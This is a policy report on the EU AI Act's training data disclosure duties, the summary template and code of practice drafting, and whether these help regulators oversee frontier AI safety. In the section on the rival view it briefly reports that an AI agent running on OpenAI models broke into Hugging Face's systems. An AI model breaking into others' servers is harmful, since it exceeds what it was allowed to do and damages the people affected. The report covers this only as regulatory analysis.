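# Training data disclosure duties and the safety oversight of frontier AI models

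## What are training data duties, and how could they serve safety oversight?

Training data duties are legal obligations on companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models to describe the data they used to build a model and, in some places, to keep a policy for respecting the copyright in that data. The best-known examples are in the European Union's AI Act and a California statute, AB 2013. Lawmakers wrote these duties mainly for authors, publishers and other rightsholders, and for people who use AI products.

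The same duties also give public authorities information about how companies build their most capable models, and legal powers to ask for more. That could help with a separate task, preventing those models from causing large-scale harm. This report uses "the foothold claim" to mean the idea that training data duties give regulators means to inspect frontier AI development more broadly.

### Training data and frontier models

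An AI model learns from examples, so its abilities depend heavily on the examples its developer chooses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes the process in stages. Developers first collect raw material, much of it from across the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out some harmful content. During pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio over weeks or months and acquires broad general knowledge. Developers then fine-tune it on smaller, more specialised datasets, such as radiological images for a medical model or people's judgements about which of two answers is better. At this stage they increasingly rely on synthetic data, which is generated by an algorithm or another AI model. They also collect user data, such as feedback from users of the finished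 product, and can train on it. The size of a dataset is a poor guide to its importance. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model, too few to show up in any general description of a pretraining collection.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. The term has no sharp boundary, so lawmakers usually set one by computing power. The AI Act covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. It classes the most capable of these as systemic-risk models, and presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations, ten times the Act's threshold, in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines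 AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) objects to any rule based on computing power because smaller models can match larger ones when developers train them on the right data.

Developers know better than regulators what data went into a model, which safety problems arose during development and how the model performed in internal tests. Outsiders cannot find out by repeating the work because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Companies also run internal models that are more capable than any they have released. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers annually on what they disclose, found them most opaque about training data, computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release. They were more willing to publish the results of tests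 for capabilities and risks. In the 2024 edition, developers scored an average of 34% for transparency about training data, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites this figure in arguing for more disclosure. These scores measure what companies tell the public, and a regulator with legal powers may see more.

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep their training data secret, including intellectual property, competition and the security of their models. Secrecy can also hide copyrighted or unlicensed material. It hinders safety oversight because auditors cannot judge how the data shaped the model.

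### Two families of law

Data and copyright duties protect people with a stake in the material or in the product. The AI Act requires every provider (the company that develops a GPAI model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name) to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. *Recital 107 Transparency obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu), one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, says the summary should help "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders" to enforce their rights. The summary should be comprehensive in scope without being technically detailed, and should take account of trade secrets. Open Future (2024), a European think tank, read "legitimate interests" broadly and argued that people and groups may need training data information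 for many reasons besides copyright. Even on that reading, the summary serves people who have rights to enforce, and a regulator worried about biological weapons would want different details.

Safety duties target large-scale harm, regardless of who owns the data. Under the AI Act, they apply only to systemic-risk models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers that providers of these models must address, including cyberattacks, incidents with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, AI that escapes human control, manipulation of people on a harmful scale, and damage to fundamental rights.

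The technical documentation that providers of GPAI models must generally keep belongs partly to both families. It is a confidential file that covers a model's data and computing power, among other things, and providers must give it to the regulator on request. Article 53 contains this duty alongside the copyright policy and the public summary, but the file is meant for a public authority and covers far more than copyright. Much of the foothold claim's plausibility comes from this file. A critic could fairly reply that it is an ordinary supervisory record that happens to share an article with the copyright rules.

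### The AI Act, the AI Office and the code of practice

The AI Act is an EU regulation that sorts AI systems by risk, bans a few practices and sets separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of these models. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

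The rules arrived in phases. The Commission published three documents in the summer of 2025 (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026), just before the duties began. For the next year, the AI Office could only engage informally with providers. It sent its first formal demands three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers.

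| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 10, 18 and 24 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the code of practice, guidelines on who falls under the rules, and the template for the public summary |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties on GPAI providers begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce them, with fines |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
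| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

A later amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to December 2027 or later. It did not change the date when enforcement begins for GPAI models.

### Four routes from data duties to safety oversight

The foothold claim combines four arguments, and each could hold while the others fail.

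Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the AI Office's powers as a sequence that starts with demanding documents. If the documents prove insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model, with access that may extend to source code. It can then require changes or even withdrawal from the market. For example, if officials couldn't tell from a provider's file on its training data whether the company was complying, they could ask to test the model through its programming interface. How far the Office can go on a question about copyright alone depends on the conditions the Act sets for an evaluation.

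The record route relies on the records a company must create to account for its data, which safety staff can also use. Publishers might want a list of the databases in a training set to look for their own books, while a biosecurity specialist could search the same list for collections of virology papers. Such a list is relevant to safety because, in research cited by Bengio and colleagues, filtering the training data kept models from developing dangerous capabilities, including knowledge about biological threats. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) come closest to a scholarly statement of this route in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*. They observe that earlier work had mostly examined how data can harm consumers and creators, and ask instead how data could give authorities new ways to govern frontier models.

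A company can leave things out of its training data records, and a regulator has little chance of tracking the data independently because data is easy to copy and increasingly easy to synthesise. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) proposes pairing data rules with monitoring of computing power, because training at frontier scale needs hardware that authorities can detect and count. Monitoring hardware would show that a company trained a model, and the records would show what data it used. The regulator would still depend on the company to report that data honestly. The pairing makes it harder to hide an entire training run, but does much less to stop a company from omitting one small dataset.

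Data duties can also serve safety oversight by an institutional route, because enforcing them gives an authority staff, contacts and procedures that it can use for safety work. An official who has spent months corresponding with a company about its public summary will know whom to call when one of its models breaks into someone else's servers. The first formal requests show how close the two kinds of work are in practice. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that in August 2026 the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. In the same week, it asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Mätzler adds that contact before August had been "very cooperative".

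The AI Office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models, all of which can carry either kind of information. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget, though *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) describes an expansion of that size as already under way. One agency therefore does both jobs, but these figures are not evidence that the copyright work built up the safety team, which has its own staff and mandate.

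The precedent route is slower and depends on courts and legislatures. Once judges have upheld a duty to publish facts about training data, and companies have grown used to it, a legislature may find it easier to make them publish safety tests too. Some lawmakers already want to extend data disclosure. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) discusses a European Parliament report that calls for an itemised list of every copyrighted work used in training, and for similar disclosure of later uses of that content. The paper also covers a US bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would require developers to publish records of the data they use in training and when a model runs. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, would enforce this requirement.

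Disclosure duties are spreading in these proposals, but the new provisions still serve copyright. The same study finds that disclosure rules keep falling short of what enforcement would need, even for rightsholders. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* offers a better link to safety. It treats AB 2013 and the AI Act's data rules as part of a wider transparency policy that includes risk mitigation, and argues that knowing about developers' safety practices helps lawmakers decide whether they need to intervene further.

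### The rival view

Someone who wants strong safety oversight can still doubt that training data duties help, because safety duties have their own legal basis. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks, and the AI Office can demand evidence of this directly. It did so in August 2026, when it asked about model theft without first having to win a dispute over newspaper content in training data.

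A recent incident supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Euractiv had reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act. Whichever came first, the relevant duty was the safety duty to report serious incidents, and officials would have learned nothing about the break-in from a summary of training content.

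The best defense of data duties is that they cover GPAI models below the systemic-risk class, where Article 55 does not apply. If *Data-Centric AI Governance* is right about small models trained on well-chosen data, some dangerous models will fall below that class, and the Article 53 documents may be all that the AI Office can routinely request for them. Data duties are therefore more useful for catching models that the safety rules miss than for scrutinizing the leading laboratories.

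A stronger form of the rival view holds that data duties harm safety oversight, partly by taking up staff time. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate its few enforcement staff on the small number of companies with the most capable models. Sending copyright letters to more than 30 companies spreads staff more thinly, although the letters probably need less specialist labour than a model evaluation.

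Data rules may also use up political support that safety rules need. X accepted the safety chapter of the code of practice but not the chapters on transparency and copyright, which suggests that a developer can object to data rules while tolerating safety rules. But X is only one company, and its reasons can't be inferred from its signature alone. The EU also faces pressure from Washington. After Brussels announced a fine of €890 million against Google under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large platforms, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. That dispute was about EU digital enforcement in general. It shows that the Commission has limited room for confrontation, but not whether copyright duties use up any of the room that safety enforcement needs.

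The remaining danger is that a company can challenge a disclosure law in court. In the United States, a successful constitutional challenge to AB 2013 could give other companies arguments against laws that require safety disclosures. The weaker law would then have created a precedent against the more important ones instead of a precedent for them.

The two views disagree about how much less the AI Office could learn or do about a dangerous model if the AI Act contained only its safety duties. For systemic-risk models, the foothold claim needs cases in which a data record revealed something that direct safety questions had missed, or in which a copyright inquiry led to an examination of the model. Showing that the AI Office sends both kinds of question at about the same time is not enough.

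## What must a company record and publish about its training data?

Article 53 of the AI Act requires a provider to write two files about each GPAI model, publish a summary of its training content and adopt a copyright policy. These go to different readers, and the public gets the least detail about the data. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, lists the duties in four points:

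- (a) The provider keeps technical documentation on the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and gives it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- (b) The provider gives a shorter file to downstream developers, the companies that want to build the model into their own products.
- (c) The provider adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including any statement by a rightsholder that a work is off limits.
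- (d) The provider publishes a summary of the training content, using the Commission's template.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must offer the downstream file without being asked. They keep the technical documentation internally until the AI Office requests it, so a company could comply for years before any official reads the most detailed record of its data.

### The technical documentation

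Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* reproduces in full. Every provider must describe the model's architecture, its number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns), the training methods, and the main design choices with the reasons for them. On data, the file must cover:

- the type and provenance of the data used for training, testing and validation;
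- how the provider obtained and selected the data;
- curation methods, such as cleaning and filtering;
- the number of data points, their scope and their main characteristics;
- any measures for detecting unsuitable sources, and methods for detecting bias.

The provider must also record the computing power it used, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

A safety specialist could use several of these entries. For example, a developer that removed papers on making viruses more transmissible must describe its filtering method. But Annex XI does not specify how detailed the description must be. The provider might write one sentence about removing harmful content, and the AI Office would have to ask what it removed. The annex also requires the number of data points but does not specify a separate figure for each source. Providers must supply all this "as appropriate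 to the size and risk profile of the model", which excuses a small developer from some detail and gives the AI Office grounds to expect more from a large one.

Providers of systemic-risk models must add a second part that describes in detail their evaluation strategies and results, their adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and the system's architecture. This part has no separate entry for training data, although a description of how the company fine-tuned the model may mention it. The Act therefore requires much the same data record from a leading laboratory as from the maker of a mid-sized model.

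Under Article 53, the Commission may amend the annex through a delegated act, a form of secondary law, to keep up with technological developments. It could use this power to add an entry on hazardous scientific content without reopening the AI Act itself.

Downstream developers get a reduced version, set out in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. It includes the type and provenance of the data and the curation methods, but omits the number of data points, the computing power and the energy consumption. The table compares what each reader receives.

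| Item | Public summary | Downstream file | Technical documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Names of the largest public datasets and scraped sites, general descriptions of most other sources | Type and provenance | Type and provenance, and how the provider obtained and selected the data |
| Quantity | One of three broad size bands | Not required | Number of data points |
| Curation | Measures on copyright opt-outs and illegal content | Curation methods | Curation methods and checks for unsuitable sources |
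| Computing power and training time | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Test results | Not required | Enough to understand capabilities and limitations | Evaluation results, in more detail for systemic-risk models |

### The template for the public summary

The template is mandatory, unlike the code of practice. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires companies to publish the summary by the time the model reaches the EU market, on their own website and wherever they distribute the model. The summary must cover all data used at every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, whether or not anyone holds rights in it. It can leave out material that the finished model retrieves while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on it.

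The template has three sections. In the first, on general information, the provider identifies itself and the model, describes the languages and types of content in the data, and gives the date it last collected data. It also ticks a size band for each modality (kind of data). For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The bands for images divide at 1 million and 1 billion images, and those for audio and video at 10,000 and 1 million hours. The bands are so wide that a developer that trained on 2 billion tokens ticks the same box as one that trained on 9 trillion.

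The second section lists the data sources, and the detail required varies with the source:

- Public datasets are collections that anyone can download free of charge, such as snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The provider must name and link to each "large" one, meaning one that exceeds 3% of all the public data it used in that modality. A general description is enough for the rest.
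- For datasets licensed from rightsholders, the provider states only whether it has such agreements and which modalities they cover.
- For private datasets from other third parties, such as data brokers, the provider names the main ones if their existence is publicly known and otherwise describes them in general terms.
- For data it scraped from the internet, the provider names its crawlers (programs that visit and copy web pages). It describes how they treat paywalls and other barriers, gives the dates of collection, and lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.
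- For user data, the provider states whether it trained on conversations with its model or on data from its other products, and describes those products.
- For synthetic data, the provider names any models on the market that it used to generate the data and gives some information about any others.
- A narrative description covers everything else, such as scanned books and examples labelled by hired workers.

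Under the 3% rule, a provider never has to name more than 33 public datasets in one modality. If it used 10 trillion tokens of public text, it need not name any dataset below 300 billion tokens, and a specialised scientific collection could easily be that small. The list of domains is also incomplete because it covers only sites that the provider crawled itself or hired someone to crawl. A company that instead downloads a Common Crawl snapshot reports the snapshot's name and a link. For small firms, the cap of 1,000 listed domains applies once they have scraped more than 20,000.

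The entry on synthetic data may interest safety researchers more than rightsholders, because outsiders might learn from it that an internal model exists. If a company trains a public model on the output of a stronger model that it has never released, it must provide information about the unreleased model. The Commission requires the company to describe that model's training data only if it knows what the data is, and only in as much detail as rightsholders need or as it takes to stop companies from using a second model to hide their sources.

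In the third section, on data processing, the provider describes how it respected copyright opt-outs and what it did to avoid or remove illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. The Commission expressly excludes "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model". A company that adds a lot of advanced chemistry to its training data to make the model better at science, or removes lawful virology papers as a precaution, has no duty to mention it in this section. It could report either choice in an optional box.

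A provider that trains its model further must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data would materially change it. For models that were on the market before August 2025, the provider may leave out information that is missing or would take disproportionate effort to recover, if it states and justifies the gaps. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* found five summaries in a January 2026 search.

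### A worked example

Suppose Larkfield, an invented company too large to count as a small or medium-sized firm, releases a text model with 55 billion parameters. It trained the model on 12 trillion tokens, using about 4 × 10^24 computing operations, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. Its own crawler collected 10.5 trillion tokens from 3 million domains. Two newspaper groups licensed 40 billion tokens of articles to Larkfield, and conversations with its chatbot supplied another 60 billion. The remaining 1.4 trillion tokens are synthetic text from a larger, unreleased Larkfield model.

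| Source | In the public summary | Only in the technical documentation |
|---|---|---|
| All data | Text, more than 10 trillion tokens | The 12 trillion total, computing power and training time |
| Web crawl | Crawler's name and behaviour, collection dates, types of site, the 300,000 largest domains | How Larkfield selected and filtered pages |
| Licensed news | Larkfield has licences for text | Which publishers supplied the articles, and how Larkfield selected them |
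| User chats | Larkfield trained on text from its chatbot | How many chats it used and how it selected them |
| Synthetic data | Larkfield generated text with an unreleased model, with some information about that model | How it produced the text and decided what to keep |

The right-hand column assumes that Larkfield interprets Annex XI as requiring detail. A provider that wanted to disclose less could describe the provenance of the news data as "commercial licences" and give one total for the number of data points.

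Now suppose that the crawl included 6 billion tokens of virology research, and that Larkfield's biosecurity staff removed half because they thought some of it was dangerous. The remaining 3 billion tokens would make up 0.025% of the training data. A biologist reading the public summary might recognise some journals' websites among the 300,000 domains, but the summary would not show how much virology research the model was trained on, or that Larkfield had removed any. The papers were lawful, so their removal does not belong in the section on illegal content.

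The technical documentation should mention the filter. Larkfield's model is not in the systemic-risk class, so the company has no duty under Article 55 to assess biological risks. This file may therefore be the only place where the AI Office could learn of the filter. Officials would still have to request the file and notice the entry, and they would probably have to ask again to find out what the filter missed.

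### The copyright policy and rights reservations

The copyright policy governs how a company collects data. It relies on an exception in the EU's 2019 copyright directive for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text and data for patterns, trends or other information. Under Article 4 of the directive, anyone may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them and the rightsholder has not opted out. The opt-out is called a rights reservation. The exception matters for the AI Act because, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* explains, mining protected works involves copying them, so a developer needs either permission or an exception.

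A provider's policy must therefore enable it to find and obey reservations of rights, using state-of-the-art technology where necessary. The most familiar tool for reserving rights is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages crawlers should not visit. It works badly for an author whose novel appears on someone else's website, because the author does not control that site's file.

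Lawyers disagree about what form a valid opt-out must take. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of copyright scholars, observed that doubts about how to express an opt-out were among the reasons developers were turning to licences by default. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded policy brief, defends the opt-out system but wants standard machine-readable opt-outs and clear criteria for their validity.

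A shift towards licensing would make public summaries less informative. For licensed data, a company need only say whether it used any and in which modalities, because the Commission reasons that rightsholders already know about their own contracts. This makes sense for a newspaper that licensed its articles, but it doesn't help an outside researcher trying to work out what a model has learned. If a company licensed an archive of chemistry journals, the researcher would learn from the summary only that the company had licensed some text.

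The policy can help safety staff modestly. A company that wants to prove it respected reservations has a reason to log which pages it collected and when, and a biosecurity team can search those logs too. But the Act does not require such logs, and a crawler can check for a reservation as it visits a page without recording the check. Providers also do not have to publish the policy, although the Commission encourages them to publish a summary.

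### Training outside the EU

Many leading developers are American companies, so it matters whether the copyright duty applies to training outside the EU. Recital 106 of the AI Act supports a broad reading. It states that any provider that places a model on the EU market should have a copyright policy, wherever the copying for training took place. Otherwise a company could gain an advantage by training in a country with weaker copyright standards.

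However, this rule appears only in a recital. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) points out that Article 53 itself does not mention conduct outside the EU, and that recitals help courts interpret the articles but have less legal force. A provider could accept that it needs a policy and still argue that EU copyright law does not govern copies it made in California, which would leave the policy with little effect.

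The Court of Justice of the EU may eventually settle the matter. In Like Company v Google, its first case on generative AI, a Hungarian company that runs web portals says Google used its articles to train the Gemini models and to answer users' questions. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who proposes a solution to the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. The Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) states that the opinion does not bind the judges, who will give their judgment later.

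Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the two questions about training because they were hypothetical. Like Company had no evidence that Google trained Gemini on its articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' right in this case covers.

He discussed them anyway. In his view, the exception for text and data mining generally lets developers train language models on protected works. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) adds the condition that publishers have not opted out. Developers also need lawful access, which rules out obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites, according to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026).

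Training outside the EU belongs to the same hypothetical part of the case. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) considers whether EU law can protect rightsholders against it, but Szpunar warns that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. If the judges follow his advice, they will leave the question open. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) notes that two more Hungarian cases on generative AI are pending before the Court.

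The answer matters less for safety oversight than for publishers. The duties to keep technical documentation and publish a summary apply because a provider places its model on the EU market, and the summary must cover all training data, including data not protected by copyright. A ruling that EU copyright law does not apply outside the EU would weaken the copyright policy, but providers would still have to produce both documents.

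Like Company could not show in this case that its articles were in the training data, which is a gap the public summary should fill. But a summary might not have helped, because one of the company's portals publishes local news about Lake Balaton, and a site like that would appear only if it ranked in the top tenth of the domains that Google scraped. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a site below the cut-off, but providers may refuse.

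### Limits on detail and on checking

Recital 107 calls for summaries that are broad rather than technically detailed, so the Commission requires providers to cover every kind of source but give few specifics about each. Providers do not have to list individual works or reveal the exact mix of their data, which the Commission regards as commercially sensitive. It asks for more detail only where people need it to exercise their rights under EU law. The Commission hopes researchers will use the summaries to study a model's risks and limitations, but the purposes it lists do not include preventing a model from helping someone make a weapon.

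Under the European Commission's *Recital 108*, the AI Office should monitor whether a provider has a copyright policy and has published a summary, without a "work-by-work assessment of the training data in terms of copyright compliance". The Commission adds in its explanatory notice that the Office will not check whether a provider used specific content. The Office may verify that the provider filled in the template correctly, demand corrections and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

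This makes the summary a weak starting point for an inspection. If Larkfield left 50,000 domains off its list, officials could not tell by reading it. They could compare the summary with the technical documentation, but both come from Larkfield.

However, the restriction in Recital 108 refers to the copyright policy and the summary, not to the technical documentation. On this reading, the AI Office can still ask how a provider selected and filtered its biology data, because that question concerns the contents of the technical documentation, not copyright. A provider might object that such questions amounted to a work-by-work check, but that objection would be hard to defend if officials asked about categories of data.

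Trade secret protection also restricts what the public can see more than what the regulator can see. A provider can protect trade secrets when it writes the summary and the downstream file. It cannot withhold them from the technical documentation on that ground alone, because Article 53 provides for the authorities to receive trade secrets and requires them to keep the information confidential. Independent researchers cannot see that documentation, so any safety benefit depends on whether officials have the time and expertise to recognise a worrying entry.

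### Which models and companies the duties cover

The European Commission uses computing power as its first test of whether a model is general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The Commission describes this amount of computing power as typical of a model with one billion parameters trained on a large dataset. It is a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold.

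This figure is an indicator. A model above it falls outside the rules if it can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, and an unusually versatile model below it may fall inside them. The draft guidelines had set the figure ten times lower, at 10^22, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that by the time the final version appeared, the research group Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be. The data duties therefore extend well beyond the few companies at the frontier.

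The duties in Article 53 fall on model providers. Organisations that only compile datasets or only use somebody else's model have no obligations under it. A company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. It then has to document only its own changes and the data it added.

That threshold suits copyright better than safety. If training the original model took 3 × 10^24 operations, a company could use almost 10^24 more to fine-tune it before having to record the new data. Fine-tuning on a small dataset takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who fine-tuned a model on laboratory protocols for growing viruses would in most cases have no duty under Article 53 to record the data.

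The rules also only partly cover models that a company never releases. The Act's definition of a GPAI model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for a process that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. A model used only for experiments inside the company would normally need no file, but its provider must still notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the systemic-risk threshold.

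Open-source providers are exempt from keeping the technical documentation and writing the downstream file if they release the model under a free licence, make no money from it, and publish its weights (the learned parameters), its architecture and information on how to use it. The Commission reasons that such releases support research and are already transparent. But none of these materials shows what data the developer used or whether it respected copyright, so open-source providers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary. The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models.

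This exemption is a problem for the foothold claim, because data duties matter most for capable models below the systemic-risk class. If Larkfield released its model as open source, it would no longer have to keep technical documentation, and no document required by the Act would mention its virology filter. Anyone could download and fine-tune the model, and the AI Office would have only a public summary and a copyright policy to work from.

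## How did drafting and lobbying change the data and copyright rules?

The public summary began as a narrower copyright measure. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament proposed some in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT appeared. Its amendments would have required developers of generative models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law". In the final Act of 2024, the summary covers "the content used for training", whether or not that content is protected by copyright.

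That change made the duty more useful for safety. For example, a file of viral gene sequences contains facts, not works of authorship, so the Parliament's version would not have required a developer to disclose it. The change also meant that developers would not have to work out which of several billion web pages were under copyright.

The negotiators also weakened the Parliament's data governance rule. The Parliament wanted developers to use only datasets subject to "appropriate data governance measures", including checks on whether the sources were suitable. The final Act only requires providers of GPAI models to describe in their technical documentation any measures they have for detecting unsuitable sources, so a provider with no such measures can write that it has none.

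Neither text defined "sufficiently detailed". The legislators left that to the AI Office's template, and left much of what the copyright policy and technical documentation meant in practice to the code of practice. Companies, creators and campaigners therefore kept arguing over the template and the code.

### Four commitments in four versions

Independent experts wrote the code. The AI Office appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). They drew on comments from more than 1,000 stakeholders and produced three drafts and a final text in eight months. The table tracks four commitments across all four versions.

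| Commitment | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check datasets from third parties | "Reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract | Obtain assurances, test them, and sample the data if they fall short | "Reasonable efforts" to learn whether the crawler obeyed robots.txt | None |
| Avoid piracy sites | "Reasonable measures" | Reasonable measures to exclude "widely known" sites | "Reasonable efforts" to exclude sites that courts or authorities recognise | Exclude sites that courts or authorities recognise |
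| Publish the copyright policy | Publish measures on opt-outs, but not the policy | Publish a summary of the policy | "Encouraged" to publish a summary | "Encouraged" to publish a summary |
| Give documentation to the AI Office | On request | On request | On request, where "strictly necessary" | On request, where "necessary" |

**Third-party datasets.** AI companies buy some data from brokers and download more from public collections, so someone else has often decided what to collect. The first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice required a company to ask its supplier how the supplier had found and obeyed copyright opt-outs, according to the law firm Bristows' *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

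The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, went much further. It would have had a company acquiring a private dataset ask the supplier about the copyright status of the contents, lawful access to them and compliance with the limits of copyright exceptions. The company would then have checked whether the answers were plausible. If it could not get sufficient assurances, as was likely with a free public dataset, it would have read the dataset's description and analysed "random samples" of the contents. It would also have recorded the assurances and, unless it was a small or medium-sized firm, its own assessment.

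Sampling was the closest any version came to making companies examine other people's datasets. Suppose a developer downloaded 50 million scientific documents and checked a random sample of 1,000 for copyright. If 2% of the collection were virology, the sample would include about 20 virology papers, and a biosecurity specialist who read the assessment might learn that the subject was well represented. But if the collection contained 50 especially dangerous papers, the sample would have only a one in 1,000 chance of including any of them. A regulator could have used such a copyright check to learn roughly what a dataset covered, but not to establish that it was safe.

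*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) reduced the check on data crawled by someone else to whether the crawler had obeyed robots.txt. A company that used such data without the rightsholders' permission would make reasonable efforts to find out, and looking at the supplier's website could be enough.

The final text has no such commitment. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, took part in the drafting. Its *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the chair spoke of dropping the check because of "criticisms from all categories of stakeholders". These critics may have had different objections, since a publisher could have found the March version worthless while a developer found it unworkable.

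The commitment to avoid piracy sites became narrower and then firmer. Under the December 2024 draft, companies would have taken reasonable measures to avoid "widely known" piracy sites, and would have judged for themselves which sites were well known. In March 2025 the drafters limited the commitment to sites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area had recognised as piracy sites. The Swedish anti-piracy group Rättighetsalliansen objected in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* that court proceedings are slow and pirate services numerous, so AI companies could scrape nearly any book or film from a site that no court had yet ruled on.

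*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) kept that limit but removed the words "make reasonable efforts", so signatories now simply commit to exclude the recognised sites. It also dropped the March draft's restriction to sites with "no substantial legitimate uses", which signatories could have used as an excuse for not excluding a site.

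However, the commitment covers only crawlers that a company runs itself or has someone run on its behalf. If a developer downloads a collection of pirated books that a stranger compiled, copyright law still applies, but the code no longer specifically commits the developer to check the collection. After the March draft, COMMUNIA raised the wider problem in *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025).

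The December 2024 draft would have committed signatories to "making publicly available" a summary of their copyright policy, apart from trade secrets and other confidential information. From the March 2025 draft on, they were only "encouraged" to do so. COMMUNIA calls the final text a missed opportunity that abandons "all public disclosure commitments".

The final version strengthened one disclosure commitment. The March 2025 draft required companies to take reasonable measures to let rightsholders find out about their crawlers and how they treated opt-outs, "for example by making public such information". The final version drops "for example" and commits signatories to publishing the information and offering automatic notice of changes, such as through a web feed. A newspaper can therefore learn which crawlers a signatory uses, even if it never sees the signatory's copyright policy.

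**Documentation for the AI Office.** The Act provides for the AI Office to receive the technical documentation "upon request", and no version of the code would have sent it routinely. The drafters argued about how freely the Office could ask for it. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) introduced a condition that requests should cover only items "strictly necessary" for the Office's tasks.

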